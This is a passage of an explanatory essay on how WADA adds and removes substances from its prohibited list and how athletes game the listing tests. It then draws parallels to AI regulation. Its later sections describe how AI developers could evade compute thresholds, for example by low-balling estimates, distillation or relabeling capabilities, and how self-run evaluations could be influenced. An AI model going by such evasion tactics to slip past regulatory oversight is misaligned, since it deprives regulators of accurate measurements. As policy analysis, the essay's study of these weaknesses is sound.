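- no reasonable alternative existed.

This rule requires every criterion to be met, so it is much harder to satisfy than the listing test. International federations decide on applications from international-level athletes, and national anti-doping organisations handle the rest. The exemptions make a broad list more tolerable, since WADA can ban a useful medicine without denying it to every athlete who is ill.

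WADA can also monitor a substance without banning it. Under the Monitoring Program, laboratories report how often they find certain substances, and WADA shares anonymous totals for each sport. A positive result is not an offence. In 2026 the programme included caffeine and nicotine in competition. It can also track banned substances when sport's rules allow their use, such as the painkillers fentanyl and tramadol outside competition.

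WADA has been reviewing the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide, sold under names such as Ozempic and Mounjaro, since 2024. Rapid weight loss could help a boxer qualify for a lighter class. But in September 2026 WADA's science director, Olivier Rabin, said there was "not enough evidence available" to conclude with confidence that the drugs met the criteria, as Mile A Minute's *Weight-loss drugs like Ozempic and Mounjaro avoid WADA’s banned list in 2027* (2026) reported. One study of the drugs in sport was already under way, and WADA had started another. Its Executive Committee will reconsider the question in September 2027. WADA can monitor a drug instead of banning or ignoring it, but monitoring mainly measures how many athletes use the drug, so WADA still needs separate research to find out whether it helps or harms them.

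### EPO and the three criteria

EPO is a hormone that the body makes naturally, and doctors prescribe it for anaemia. Sport Integrity Australia uses it to illustrate each criterion.

Extra EPO meets the performance criterion because it increases the number of red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles, and this gives an athlete an advantage in endurance sports. It also meets the health criterion because it thickens the blood, which raises the risk of heart attacks and seizures, and people have died from using it. Meeting these two criteria is enough to make EPO eligible for a ban. The agency argues that EPO also violates the spirit of sport, because the athlete's performance no longer comes only from natural talent and hard work.

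EPO has one of WADA's strictest listings because it is banned at all times and is not a specified substance. The same class covers modified versions of EPO, drugs that imitate it, and substances such as cobalt and xenon that activate the body's response to low oxygen. An athlete who needs EPO as medicine can still apply for an exemption.

The case would be much less clear if someone developed a form of EPO with no health risk. Training at altitude also raises the number of red blood cells, because the body makes more of its own EPO in thin air. The drug and the training would then both meet the performance criterion but not the health-risk criterion. Under the two-of-three rule, WADA could justify banning the drug and allowing the training only if it found that the drug violates the spirit of sport and the training does not.

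## What has been added to and taken off the doping list, and why?

EPO has been on the list for as long as WADA has existed, but WADA has changed the status of several less clear-cut substances. Since 2004 it has removed caffeine, alcohol, a hair-loss drug and cannabidiol (a compound in cannabis that doesn't make people high), and added xenon, meldonium, tramadol and carbon monoxide. It also removed the decongestant pseudoephedrine and later put it back. The three criteria explain only some of these decisions. Others depended on whether laboratories could distinguish doping from ordinary behaviour, or on whether somebody else could enforce the rule.

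### Caffeine, finasteride, alcohol and cannabidiol

The International Olympic Committee treated caffeine as doping if an athlete's urine contained more than 12 micrograms per millilitre, which normally takes several cups of strong coffee in a short time. But doses of about 3 to 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight improve endurance and usually leave an athlete below that limit. A lower limit would have caught people who had coffee with breakfast. People also break down caffeine at very different speeds, so two athletes who had the same amount could get different results.

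WADA dropped caffeine in January 2004, citing ordinary consumption and these differences in metabolism. It did not find that caffeine was ineffective. Caffeine clearly meets the performance criterion, but moderate amounts carry little health risk, so WADA could put it back only by finding that the way athletes use it is dangerous or by deciding that it violates the spirit of sport.

WADA has monitored caffeine since it removed the ban. *Prevalence of caffeine use in elite athletes* (Del Coso, Muñoz and Muñoz-Guerra, 2011) measured caffeine in 20,686 urine samples from 2004 to 2008. About three quarters contained caffeine, but only 0.6% exceeded the old limit. Removing the ban doesn't seem to have led many athletes to take extreme doses.

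Finasteride, a treatment for baldness, was added to the list in 2005 as a masking agent. Masking agents are exempt from the usual requirement to meet at least two of the three criteria. Finasteride blocks an enzyme that processes testosterone and so changes the steroid pattern that laboratories look for in urine. The American skeleton racer Zach Lund had taken it for years and declared it on his doping forms, but did not notice the rule change. He was banned for a year and missed the 2006 Winter Olympics.

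WADA removed finasteride from the list in 2009. The drug had not changed since 2005, but laboratories had learned to examine enough other steroid measurements that it could no longer hide doping. A better test is a good reason to remove a substance that was listed only because it defeated the old one.

Alcohol was a different case because WADA had banned it only in certain sports. By 2017 these were archery, air sports, motor racing and powerboating. The limit was 0.1 grams per litre of blood, a fifth of the drink-driving limit in much of Europe. A drunk racing driver is dangerous, but a breath test at the track deals with that better than a worldwide doping code does. WADA dropped alcohol from the list in 2018 and gave the federations notice so that they could write and enforce their own rules. It said that it didn't want to weaken safety in these sports, and that federations would have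 more flexibility to set limits that suited them.

WADA exempted cannabidiol in the same year because the compound doesn't act on the body as THC does. All other cannabinoids stayed on the list. The exemption is of limited use to athletes because products made from cannabis plants often contain some THC, and an athlete who takes a contaminated oil is still responsible for a positive test.

### Pseudoephedrine, off and on again

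Pseudoephedrine is a stimulant in many cold remedies. At the 2000 Olympics, the Romanian gymnast Andreea Răducan lost a gold medal after a team doctor gave her a cold tablet. Her sample contained about 90 micrograms of pseudoephedrine per millilitre, above the limit of 25.

WADA took pseudoephedrine off the list in 2004 but monitored its use. Over the next five years, laboratories reported it more and more often, sometimes at concentrations too high to come from ordinary treatment of a cold. There was also evidence that large doses improve performance. In *Pseudoephedrine enhances performance in 1500-m runners* (2006), Hodges and colleagues found that seven runners ran about 2% faster than on a placebo after taking 2.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, nearly three times the usual single dose for a 70-kilogram person. The sample was small, but a 2% improvement is large in a four-minute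 race.

WADA restored the ban in 2010, in competition only and with a much higher limit of 150 micrograms per millilitre. It based the limit on studies of how much of the drug people excrete after different doses, and advised athletes to stop taking it at least 24 hours before competing. Răducan's sample would have been well within the new limit.

This is probably the best example of monitoring working as intended. WADA took a common medicine off the list, saw signs of misuse and wrote a narrower ban. The new limit still caught some people who were only taking the medicine as treatment. The Swedish ice hockey player Nicklas Bäckström missed the 2014 Olympic final because of an allergy medicine he had taken for years. The IOC later gave him his silver medal.

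### Cannabis

Cannabis is banned only in competition, but the body stores THC in fat and releases it slowly, so a urine test can be positive days or weeks after someone smoked it. In 2013, WADA raised the limit for THC's main breakdown product from 15 to 150 nanograms per millilitre, so that laboratories would mostly report athletes who had used cannabis close to an event.

An athlete who was not intoxicated while competing can exceed even the higher limit. In June 2021, the sprinter Sha'Carri Richardson won the 100 metres at the US Olympic trials and then tested positive for cannabis. She said she had used it in Oregon, where it is legal, after a reporter told her that her biological mother had died.

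The 2021 Code had just introduced lighter penalties for substances of abuse. An athlete who shows that the use was out of competition and unrelated to performance gets a three-month ban, reduced to one month if they complete a treatment programme. Richardson got one month. But the positive test cancelled her result at the trials, so she lost her place in the Olympic 100 metres, and the American team didn't select her for the relay.

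Several sports bodies and governments had asked WADA to reconsider, and in September 2021 it agreed to a scientific review. A year later, its Executive Committee kept THC on the list. WADA's experts relied on two criteria:

- *Health.* They concluded that THC poses a risk to health, mainly neurological, and that the risk is greatest for young people, who are a large share of athletes.
- *Spirit of sport.* WADA's ethics advisers judged that using cannabis in competition violates it.

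The experts found too little evidence that cannabis improves performance physically, but they couldn't rule out a psychological benefit, such as less anxiety. This was weaker than WADA's earlier position. *Cannabis in Sport* (2011), by Huestis, Mazzoni and Rabin, two of whom worked for WADA, argued that cannabis could improve performance for some athletes and in some sports.

Under the old performance-only test, WADA would have had trouble defending the ban in 2022. Losing one criterion made no difference under the two-of-three rule, as long as the other two were still met. But those two partly overlap, because the Code named health as one of the values that make up the spirit of sport. Critics of the decision have mostly attacked the ethical finding, which is the hardest to settle with evidence.

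WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, also cited many countries' laws in support of keeping the ban. National law isn't one of the three criteria, although respect for laws is among the spirit-of-sport values. By the time of the review, several countries and American states had legalised cannabis, so this argument will weaken if the trend continues.

### Meldonium

Meldonium is a Latvian heart drug, sold as Mildronate. It makes cells burn more sugar and less fat, so they need less oxygen to produce the same energy. Doctors in Russia and other parts of eastern Europe prescribe it for angina and heart failure, but regulators in the United States and most of western Europe have never approved it.

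WADA started monitoring meldonium in January 2015. Early figures showed that many athletes were taking it, particularly in eastern Europe. *Mildronate (Meldonium) in professional sports* (Görgens et al., 2015) reported it in 182 of 8,320 samples tested in Cologne, or 2.2%. A 2015 study described in Cyclingnews' *The health risks of doping* found it in 724 of 4,316 Russian athletes, or 17%.

The most detailed picture of meldonium use came from the first European Games, in Baku in June 2015. *Meldonium use by athletes at the Baku 2015 European Games* (Stuart, Schneider and Steinbach, 2016) reported the drug in 66 of 762 urine samples, or 8.7%, and in 15 of the 21 sports. Thirteen medallists or winners were taking it. Only 23 of the 662 athletes tested had listed it among their medicines. It is unlikely that so many young, fit people had heart disease, so most must have taken it in the hope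 of performing or recovering better.

But the figures show only that athletes hoped meldonium would help. Winners took it, but so did many others, and no large trial had compared similar athletes with and without it. Jules Heuberger, who runs clinical trials in the Netherlands and co-wrote a review of the evidence on banned substances, told Cyclingnews that the evidence for meldonium even as a medicine is "almost non-existent". The manufacturer, Grindeks, also denied that it improves performance, but had an interest in keeping it legal.

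WADA approved the ban on meldonium in September 2015, effective 1 January 2016. Its published reason was evidence that athletes were using the drug "with the intention of enhancing performance", but intention is not one of the criteria. WADA could have argued that the drug had the potential to improve performance, and that taking heart medicine without a heart condition was unhealthy or against the spirit of sport. The Code gives the example of a drug that athletes wrongly believe will help them, which would fit this case quite well. But WADA did not publish which two criteria it had found the drug met.

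The ban led to many positive tests. In March 2016, the tennis player Maria Sharapova announced that she had tested positive at the Australian Open. She had taken meldonium for ten years, knew it by the brand name Mildronate, and hadn't checked the new list. A tribunal banned her for two years, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the highest court for such disputes, cut this to 15 months. The judges thought that anti-doping bodies should take reasonable steps to tell athletes about important additions to the list, including their brand names.

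By mid-April, 172 tests had come back positive, and many athletes insisted they had stopped taking meldonium before the new year. WADA could not immediately refute them, because nobody had properly studied how long the drug stays in the body. It turned out that traces can last for months.

On 13 April, WADA issued guidance for these cases. If a sample taken before 1 March contained less than 1 microgram per millilitre, the result was compatible with use before the ban, and a tribunal could find that the athlete was not at fault. WADA updated the guidance at the end of June after further excretion studies. Sports bodies lifted several suspensions, including that of the Russian swimmer Yuliya Efimova.

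The studies should have come first. WADA had a year of monitoring data, but it was little help in working out when an athlete who tested positive had taken the substance. Athletes who stopped taking it before the ban took effect still had to defend themselves, some of them in an Olympic year.

Heuberger also told Cyclingnews that the process behind the listing was "muddy" and that there seemed to have been a lot of lobbying, though he offered no direct evidence of it. His complaint about transparency is stronger, because anyone can check that WADA's announcement leaves out most of the reasoning.

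### Tramadol

The case for banning tramadol, an opioid painkiller, was much better documented. WADA put the drug on its Monitoring Program in 2012, after years of complaints from professional cycling. Riders were reportedly taking it to endure the pain of long races, and some doctors thought its side effects, dizziness and drowsiness, were causing crashes.

The monitoring data supported the complaints about cycling. In 2017, 4.4% of cyclists' in-competition samples contained tramadol, and cyclists accounted for 68% of all the samples from Olympic sports that contained it. The cycling union, the UCI, banned tramadol in races from March 2019 under its medical rules. In 2022 Nairo Quintana lost sixth place in the Tour de France after two positive tests, but he could continue to race because this wasn't a doping offence.

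Researchers also tested whether tramadol improves performance, partly with WADA funding. Holgado and colleagues (2018) gave cyclists 100 milligrams of tramadol or a placebo before a 20-minute time trial. In the first experiment, average power was about 5% higher on tramadol. In the second, the cyclists also did an attention task, and the benefit disappeared. Bejder and colleagues (2020) found that tramadol did not improve performance or impair motor control in trained cyclists.

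A later trial had a clearer result. In *Tramadol is a performance-enhancing drug in highly trained cyclists*, Mauger and colleagues (2023) had 27 cyclists ride a 25-mile time trial after tiring exercise. The cyclists were about 1.3% faster on tramadol, or 47 seconds over an hour. Pain may matter more when a rider is already tired, which could explain some of the disagreement between the trials, but the differences might also be chance. The evidence that tramadol reliably makes cyclists faster is mixed, but it is good enough for a criterion that requires only the potential to do so.

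WADA's Executive Committee approved a ban on tramadol in competition on 23 September 2022. Sport Ireland's *Prohibited List 2024* gives the reasons: monitoring had found significant use in cycling, rugby and football, the drug carries a risk of dependence, many countries control it, and WADA-funded research had confirmed its potential to improve performance. WADA could therefore defend the listing on the performance and health criteria without relying on the spirit of sport.

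The ban took effect on 1 January 2024, more than 15 months after the decision rather than the usual three or so. WADA used the extra time to inform athletes and doctors and to prepare laboratories. Sport Ireland told athletes that before the ban began they would get a recommended *washout period*, the time to leave between the last dose and the start of a competition. Athletes who took meldonium had received no such advice.

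WADA's caution also meant that athletes could race on an addictive opioid for twelve years while it monitored the drug. The UCI banned the drug five years before WADA did, on much the same health evidence, so a federation with an urgent problem doesn't have to wait for the worldwide list.

Since the ban, WADA has monitored tramadol outside competition, which could show whether athletes have switched to using it in training. It also monitors several other opioids in competition. The Athletics Integrity Unit's list for 2026 includes tapentadol, a similar painkiller that athletes might use as a substitute.

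### Xenon and carbon monoxide

WADA banned two gases, xenon and argon, without monitoring them first. Breathing xenon, an anaesthetic, can make the body respond as though it were short of oxygen, partly by producing more EPO. In February 2014, during the Winter Olympics in Sochi, journalists reported that Russian athletes had been inhaling xenon for years. WADA's Executive Committee added both gases to the list in May, and the ban began on 1 September.

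The main evidence was biological. In one experiment, mice that breathed a mixture of 70% xenon for two hours had more than double their normal EPO a day later. *Effect of acute and chronic xenon inhalation on erythropoietin, hematological parameters, and athletic performance* (Dias et al., 2019) reported that repeated doses in people raised EPO for a while but did not improve athletic performance. Xenon remains on the list, but argon, for which the evidence was even weaker, was no longer on it by 2021.

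Carbon monoxide reached the list more slowly. It is poisonous because it takes oxygen's place on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Sports scientists use small amounts to measure how much haemoglobin an athlete has, for instance before and after a training camp at altitude. Cyclingnews' *WADA moves to ban carbon monoxide rebreathers as a performance-enhancing method* traces the controversy to the 2024 Tour de France, when the website Escape Collective reported that three leading cycling teams (UAE Team Emirates, Visma-Lease a Bike and Israel-Premier Tech) had the equipment. The teams said they used it only for measurement.

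The worry was that athletes could inhale carbon monoxide repeatedly to imitate altitude training. In *Chronic Exposure to Low-Dose Carbon Monoxide Alters Hemoglobin Mass and VO2max* (Schmidt et al., 2020), volunteers took small doses five times a day for three weeks, and their haemoglobin rose by about 5%. The UCI banned use of the gas outside medical facilities in early 2025, and WADA then banned non-diagnostic use from January 2026 (Reuters, *Doping-WADA to ban non-diagnostic use of carbon monoxide*, 2025).

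WADA's explanation, quoted by Cyclingnews, was that carbon monoxide "can increase erythropoiesis under certain conditions". Erythropoiesis is the production of red blood cells. That covers the performance criterion but leaves out poisoning, which obviously meets the health-risk criterion. Most readers can supply that reason themselves, but they would find it much harder for a less familiar substance.

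The exception for diagnostic use of carbon monoxide keeps a useful test legal, but it is hard to enforce. The same equipment can be used to measure haemoglobin or to raise it, and a team that measures its riders very often may be doing both. An inspector would have to find out how many times the riders inhaled the gas and why.

WADA made both decisions without waiting for evidence that athletes who used the gas won more races. It responded to a plausible mechanism, the danger of others copying the practice, and press reports. Acting on these grounds is easier to justify for inhaled gases than for pseudoephedrine, because very few athletes need the gases for medical reasons.

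### Small changes since 2025

Changes like these are now rare. The US Anti-Doping Agency's *Athlete Advisory* reported no major change of status in either direction for 2025. Swimming World's *WADA 2025 List of Banned Substances Now in Effect (Links Here)* (2025) covered smaller relaxations that let athletes donate blood at accredited centres and lifted the ban on beta-blockers in skiing and snowboarding.

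According to USADA's 2026 *Athlete Advisory*, carbon monoxide was the only thing to go from permitted to prohibited that year. The list also named several new substances, including two relatives of the stimulant modafinil, but UKAD describes these as examples of things already banned. WADA also changed how athletes with asthma may space their doses of salmeterol, an inhaled medicine, but kept the daily maximum at 200 micrograms. Taking too much at once could have an effect beyond treating asthma.

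The reasons given for these changes are very short. WADA's *Summary of Major Modifications and Explanatory Notes 2026 Prohibited List* says that alpha-naphthoflavone, a compound that blocks the body's production of oestrogen, was named because it "has been found in supplements". This is useful to athletes who buy supplements, but it would not help someone check whether the compound belongs on the list.

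*WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (相, 2026) reports that the 2027 list, which takes effect on 1 January, has only limited changes from the 2026 version. The most closely watched decision was to keep monitoring the weight-loss drugs instead of banning them. WADA seems to be following the approach it took with tramadol, which it researched before banning.

### The pattern of decisions

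| Substance or method | What WADA did | In force | Main reason given | Monitored first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | Removed | 2004 | A limit could punish ordinary consumption | No, but monitored since |
| Finasteride | Removed | 2009 | No longer works as a masking agent | No |
| Pseudoephedrine | Restored, with a higher limit, after removal in 2004 | 2010 | Rising use and evidence that high doses help | 6 years |
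| Cannabis | Raised the urine limit tenfold | 2013 | To target use in competition | No |
| Xenon | Added | September 2014 | Stimulates the body's response to low oxygen | No |
| Meldonium | Added | 2016 | Athletes used it to try to improve performance | 1 year |
| Alcohol | Removed | 2018 | Federations can enforce their own rules | No |
| Cannabidiol | Removed | 2018 | Doesn't act like THC | No |
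| Tramadol | Added, in competition only | 2024 | Improves performance and risks dependence | 12 years |
| Carbon monoxide | Added, except for diagnosis | 2026 | Can increase red blood cells | No |

The table lists four substances that were removed for good, four that were added, and pseudoephedrine, which was both removed and added. These are the best-known changes, not a random sample, so the even split may not hold for the list as a whole. The table also leaves out the new examples that WADA names under existing classes almost every year. WADA seldom removes a whole class, so the named list tends to grow even when the scope of the ban hardly changes.

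WADA removed caffeine from the list because a fair limit was impractical, finasteride because tests improved, and alcohol because other organizations could police it. Cannabidiol is the only one of the four that it removed because of what the substance does in the body. WADA did not attribute any of the four removals to new trials showing that an established doping agent was useless.

More substances could be considered for removal. Heuberger's 2019 review, as described by Cyclingnews, looked at 23 classes of banned substances and found no evidence that most of them improve performance. The positive evidence for five classes came from 11 studies with a total of 266 participants. Many of the other drugs may well work, since often there were no studies of them. But a drug's effects are harder to study once it is listed, because the Code tells researchers to avoid giving banned substances to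 athletes, so a mistaken listing can last a long time. This is a strong argument for doing the research while a substance is only under watch, as WADA did with tramadol.

WADA monitors substances for widely varying lengths of time. It decided to ban meldonium after about nine months, pseudoephedrine after more than five years and tramadol after more than ten. It has monitored caffeine for almost 23 years without banning it again. The length of monitoring doesn't match the strength of the evidence very well, since WADA monitored meldonium for the shortest time of the three banned substances even though the case against it was the weakest. Meldonium's widespread use seems to have sped up that decision. WADA has no deadline for banning a substance or ending its monitoring, although it has set a date for its next review of the weight-loss drugs.

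WADA publicly gave some reason for each change in the table, but it rarely said which criteria a substance met and on what evidence. The 2022 cannabis review, which followed a global controversy over a famous athlete, came closest, giving a conclusion on each of the three criteria. The published reasons for tramadol also clearly match two criteria. For meldonium and carbon monoxide, outsiders have to infer at least one of the two.

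## How are listing tests gamed?

Athletes can get the benefits of a banned drug without persuading WADA to take it off the list. They can use a drug that the list doesn't name yet, keep a measurement just below a limit, or get an exemption. Athletes and sports bodies can also withhold evidence. Much less evasion has been documented in AI so far, partly because most AI rules are so new.

Some ways of avoiding a listing are legitimate. A company that trains a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold has broken no law, and if the smaller model is safer, the threshold has worked. Avoidance becomes a problem when it lowers the measurement without reducing the danger.

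### Making something the list doesn't name

In June 2003, a track and field coach told the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) that athletes were using an undetectable steroid, and sent in a used syringe. The coach named the supplier as Victor Conte of the Bay Area Laboratory Co-Operative (BALCO), a California company. Catlin, Sekera and colleagues found a new steroid, THG, in the syringe's residue, and describe the work in *Tetrahydrogestrinone* (2004). Their laboratory had reported five athletes positive by late September, according to USADA's timeline, and normal testing would have missed all of them.

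THG was not on the list by name. Dwain Chambers, the European 100 metres champion, was the first athlete to face a hearing. His lawyers argued that a chemical resemblance to banned steroids was not enough without evidence that THG improved performance. Rowbottom (2004) reported in *Athletics* that a British panel disagreed and banned him for two years. The panel found that THG was chemically and pharmacologically related to the listed steroid gestrinone. According to Chambers's solicitor, it held that the chemical relationship alone was sufficient, and acknowledged that no clinical evidence showed that THG had any effect on the human body.

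A new drug almost never has such evidence. In *THG More talk*, a set of slides from the time, Damsgaard went through the three listing criteria and found no scientific information on THG, only hints from related drugs. If WADA had to study each new compound before banning it, a chemist could keep evading the ban indefinitely by making another one. The clause that extends the list to similar substances removes most of that advantage.

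The clause can also be applied too broadly. The Colombian cyclist María Luisa Calle Williams won a bronze medal at the 2004 Olympics, but the IOC took it away because she had taken a migraine medicine containing isometheptene, which the list did not name. WADA argued that the list was open and covered every stimulant except those WADA was only monitoring. In *Maria Luisa Calle Williams v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)* (2005), the judges at the Court of Arbitration for Sport unanimously rejected this argument. They required an unlisted substance to resemble a particular substance on the list and to meet two of the three criteria. Two respected experts disagreed about whether isometheptene resembled anything on the list, so a majority of the judges found the case unproven and she got her medal back. WADA then listed isometheptene by name from 2006.

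The two rulings are hard to reconcile, because the British panel apparently thought chemical similarity was enough. The court's view is more convincing, since it would be odd if WADA needed less evidence to ban a drug it had never considered than to ban one it had. In practice the difference may be small, because the judges expected that a substance that closely resembles a banned one would almost always meet two criteria anyway.

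The rules already covered THG when athletes were taking it, but laboratories didn't know what to look for until somebody sent them a sample.

An AI developer could do the equivalent by relabeling a dangerous capability or splitting it across several models. There is no documented case of a developer doing either to escape a designation. In 2025, OpenAI split its "Model Autonomy" category into three parts and kept only one on its tracked list, but it gave a reason, and nothing suggests that it was trying to avoid restrictions. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a pair of models that are dangerous only in combination, but their example is still hypothetical.

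The EU has something like a similarity clause. Out-Law notes that the European Commission has broad scope to designate models whose impact or capabilities are equivalent to those of models above the compute threshold. But equivalence is harder to establish for models than for steroids. A chemist can compare the structures of two molecules, whereas an evaluator has to run two models on the same tasks, with the same tools and time, and then decide which differences matter. If a developer had split a capability across models, the evaluator would also have to think of testing them together.

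An AI version of THG might also be an ability that nobody thought to test for. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The companies' frameworks mostly cover categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking.

### Staying just under a number

Everyone produces testosterone, so laboratories can't detect doping just by finding it in urine. They measure its ratio to epitestosterone, a closely related compound that the body also makes. The ratio is typically about 1, and taking testosterone raises it. Sports authorities treated a ratio above 6 as suspicious until 2005, when WADA lowered the limit to 4.

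The lower limit still left considerable room for doping. If epitestosterone stays constant, an athlete with a natural ratio of 1 can raise the testosterone in their urine fourfold before reaching the limit, compared with sixfold under the old one. An athlete with a natural ratio of 0.1 can raise it fortyfold.

Such low ratios are common in some populations. Many people lack a working copy of a gene that helps the body excrete testosterone, and *The Impact of Genetics and Hormonal Contraceptives on the Steroid Profile* notes that they may not reach a ratio of 4 even when doped. *Athlete biological passport* (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024) cites a study that found this in 80% of Asian athletes but only 7% of white ones. For everyone else, BALCO's other main product was a cream that contained both testosterone and epitestosterone, so that the ratio didn't change.

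Cycling had the same problem with the drug EPO. Before a test for EPO existed, the UCI set a limit on haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells. From 1997, it stopped any man above 50% from racing, mainly to protect riders' health. According to Canadian Cycling Magazine's *Cycling Independent Reform Commission report*, dopers took the limit as permission to use EPO until their haematocrit reached 50%, and riders with naturally low levels gained most. The limit was also unfair to some clean athletes. Dragčević and colleagues cite research in which about 10% of elite male rowers had natural levels above 51%.

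The answer in both cases was to stop using one limit for everybody. The *athlete biological passport*, which began with blood measurements in 2009 and added steroids in 2014, works as follows:

1. Testers collect samples from the same athlete over months or years.
2. Software starts with the range expected for similar people, given things like sex, age and recent time at altitude.
3. After each test, it adjusts the range towards the athlete's own past results.
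4. It flags a result or a pattern that would be very unlikely in a clean athlete, usually at a 99% level.
5. Three experts review flagged cases and consider other explanations, such as illness or blood donation.

Under individual limits, an athlete whose testosterone ratio had always been about 0.5 could attract attention at 2, well below the general limit. *Urinary Steroid Profile in Elite Female Athletes in Relation to Serum Androgens* notes that several studies in men found individual limits better than general ones at detecting low doses of testosterone. Anti-doping bodies linked more than 700 sanctions to the athlete biological passport in its first ten years, according to *Fighting Doping in Elite Sports*.

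Some athletes responded with *microdosing*, taking amounts small enough to keep their results within their personal range. Riders described this to the Cycling Independent Reform Commission, which the UCI set up after the Lance Armstrong scandal. A small dose of EPO taken late in the evening could clear the body overnight, when testers didn't normally visit. Cyclingnews' *CIRC suggests that doping has gone underground with micro-dosing and TUE abuse* reports the commission's finding, based on witnesses' estimates rather than measurements, that doping now improved performance by perhaps 3–5%, down from 10–15% a decade earlier. If these estimates are roughly right, the passport and better drug tests made doping much less rewarding but did not end it. *Alternatives to serum testing for transdermal testosterone monitoring*, a 2026 review, still describes low doses of testosterone as difficult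 to detect.

Compute thresholds create a similar temptation, but there is no public evidence that a developer has cut a training run short to stay below one. The closest thing is a compliance blog, HumanXAI (2026), which advises companies to set a hard compute limit below the regulatory threshold when they fine-tune models. The blog is a weak source that gets the maximum fine wrong, and it doesn't show that anyone has followed its advice. Companies that modify other people's models have probably had little reason to follow it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the EU's AI Office, when drafting its guidelines, assumed that no existing modification was large enough to trigger the stricter duties.

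Avoidance would be hard to see from outside. If developers were stopping just short of 10²⁵ FLOP, models should cluster slightly below it, but Epoch AI's compute estimates from test scores are too imprecise to show this.

A developer close to the threshold may gain more by disputing what counts towards it. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a run that used 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could have an acceptable estimate of 0.98 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. Deliberately choosing a low figure would break the requirement to use best judgement, but this would be hard to prove. Developers can also choose between a calculation based on hardware and one based on the model's size and data. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the need for standard methods and the difficulty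 of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones.

Distillation reduces a model's counted compute much more, because the parent model's compute doesn't count. A company that spent 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a parent and 10²⁴ on a distilled version would count only about 2% of the total for the smaller model. But companies also distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, so a regulator couldn't infer from distillation alone that a company intended to avoid the rules.

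A rough equivalent of the biological passport would compare each new model with the developer's earlier ones. If a model did much better on tests than its declared compute would predict, the regulator would ask why, even if the model was far below the threshold. The cause might be distillation, an undeclared training run or a better algorithm, so the result could justify an investigation but not a penalty. Regulators would also need reliable test scores, but a developer might be able to influence those too.

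### Using the exceptions

Athletes can also take a banned drug openly if they get a therapeutic use exemption. Critics have long suspected that many of these exemptions are really used to improve performance. According to Cyclingnews, one rider told the cycling commission that 90% of them were.

Exemptions are rare, at least at the Olympics. Vernec and Healy (2020), in *Prevalence of therapeutic use exemptions at the Olympic Games*, matched WADA's records to the results of individual events at five Games from 2010 to 2018. Counting each athlete once for every event entered, they found valid exemptions in 181 of 20,139 entries, or 0.9%. The BMJ's *Prevalence of therapeutic use exemptions at the Olympic Games and Paralympic Games* summarises a later study by the same team, which found exemptions among 0.9% of Olympic athletes and 2.8% of Paralympic athletes from 2016 to 2022.

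Athletes with exemptions won 21 of the 2,062 medals in the first study. They won a medal in 11.6% of their entries, compared with 10.2% for everyone else. Richer countries win more medals and also have more doctors to diagnose asthma, so Vernec and Healy adjusted for the size of each country's team. After that adjustment, athletes with exemptions were 7% more likely to win a medal, with a confidence interval from 31% less likely to 56% more likely.

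This is good evidence that exemptions don't explain much of who wins at the Olympics. It can't rule out a moderate advantage, and both authors worked for WADA, which oversees the system. The study also provides little evidence about the drugs that worry critics most. In road cycling, all eight entries with exemptions involved inhaled asthma medicines, but the sport's main controversy has been about much stronger anti-inflammatory drugs.

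UK Parliament's *Combatting doping in sport* (2018) examined three exemptions that the cyclist Bradley Wiggins received for triamcinolone, before the Tours de France of 2011 and 2012 and the Giro d'Italia of 2013. A single doctor had approved each application. The committee of MPs believed that Team Sky had used the drug to improve Wiggins's power-to-weight ratio before the 2012 Tour, which he won, and not just to treat a medical need. It found no breach of the rules, but concluded that the exemption system was "open to abuse".

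Team Sky and Wiggins rejected the criticism, according to DW's *British parliamentary doping report slams Wiggins, Sky* (2018). Wiggins has said the drug treated his asthma and allergies and put him back on a level playing field. The UCI, which had tightened the rules for its exemption committee in 2014, said the report supported its own concerns about potential abuse.

Riders didn't always need an exemption to use triamcinolone, because it was banned only in competition. They could take it in training to lose weight before a race, and a count of exemptions doesn't include this use.

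AI rules have exceptions too, but nobody publishes comparable figures on how often companies use them. WADA can count exemptions because anti-doping bodies must enter them in a central database. Approved exemptions in WADA's annual reports rose from 636 in 2013 to 2,175 in 2016, but officials attributed the increase to better reporting rather than more applications.

The most important exception in AI is probably the one for internal use. The EU's list of prohibited practices lets a company build a system it may not sell or deploy. California's law is stricter in one respect, because its required safety frameworks must cover internal use of models. A research exception would raise a similar problem, because a developer could describe almost any work on an unreleased model as research. By contrast, an athlete's exemption covers a particular drug for a diagnosed condition and eventually expires.

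Exceptions for trusted customers, such as security firms that need a model's hacking abilities, are closer to the medical case. The AI company can check who the customer is and what they need. But it has a commercial reason to approve exceptions, so an outside body should at least be able to count the approvals.

Other exceptions apply to the developer as a whole. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* explains that a provider above the compute threshold can concede that its model has high-impact capabilities and still argue that it poses no systemic risk. Stelling and colleagues also warn about companies that measure their own risk relative to competitors. If each company may relax its safeguards when a competitor does, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

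### Influencing the evidence

Sports bodies sometimes control evidence that could embarrass them. Researchers at the University of Tübingen surveyed athletes about doping at two major athletics competitions, using a method that protects people who admit to it. The athletics federation, then called the IAAF, held up publication, saying it needed to check the methodology. A UK Parliament committee called this explanation "entirely spurious". The study took almost six years to be published, in August 2017. It measured how common doping was, which doesn't determine whether a drug belongs on the banned list, but WADA has used similar information about meldonium and tramadol when deciding whether to ban them.

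Poor records can hinder a listing decision as much as a blocked study can. When UK Anti-Doping investigated a medical package delivered to Team Sky in 2011, neither the team nor British Cycling had adequate records of what was in it. A parliamentary committee couldn't establish the contents either.

AI companies often run the tests that decide whether their own models' capabilities are designated as dangerous, and they choose the tasks, the tools, the time allowed and when to stop. In sport, a doping officer usually collects the athlete's sample and an accredited laboratory analyses it.

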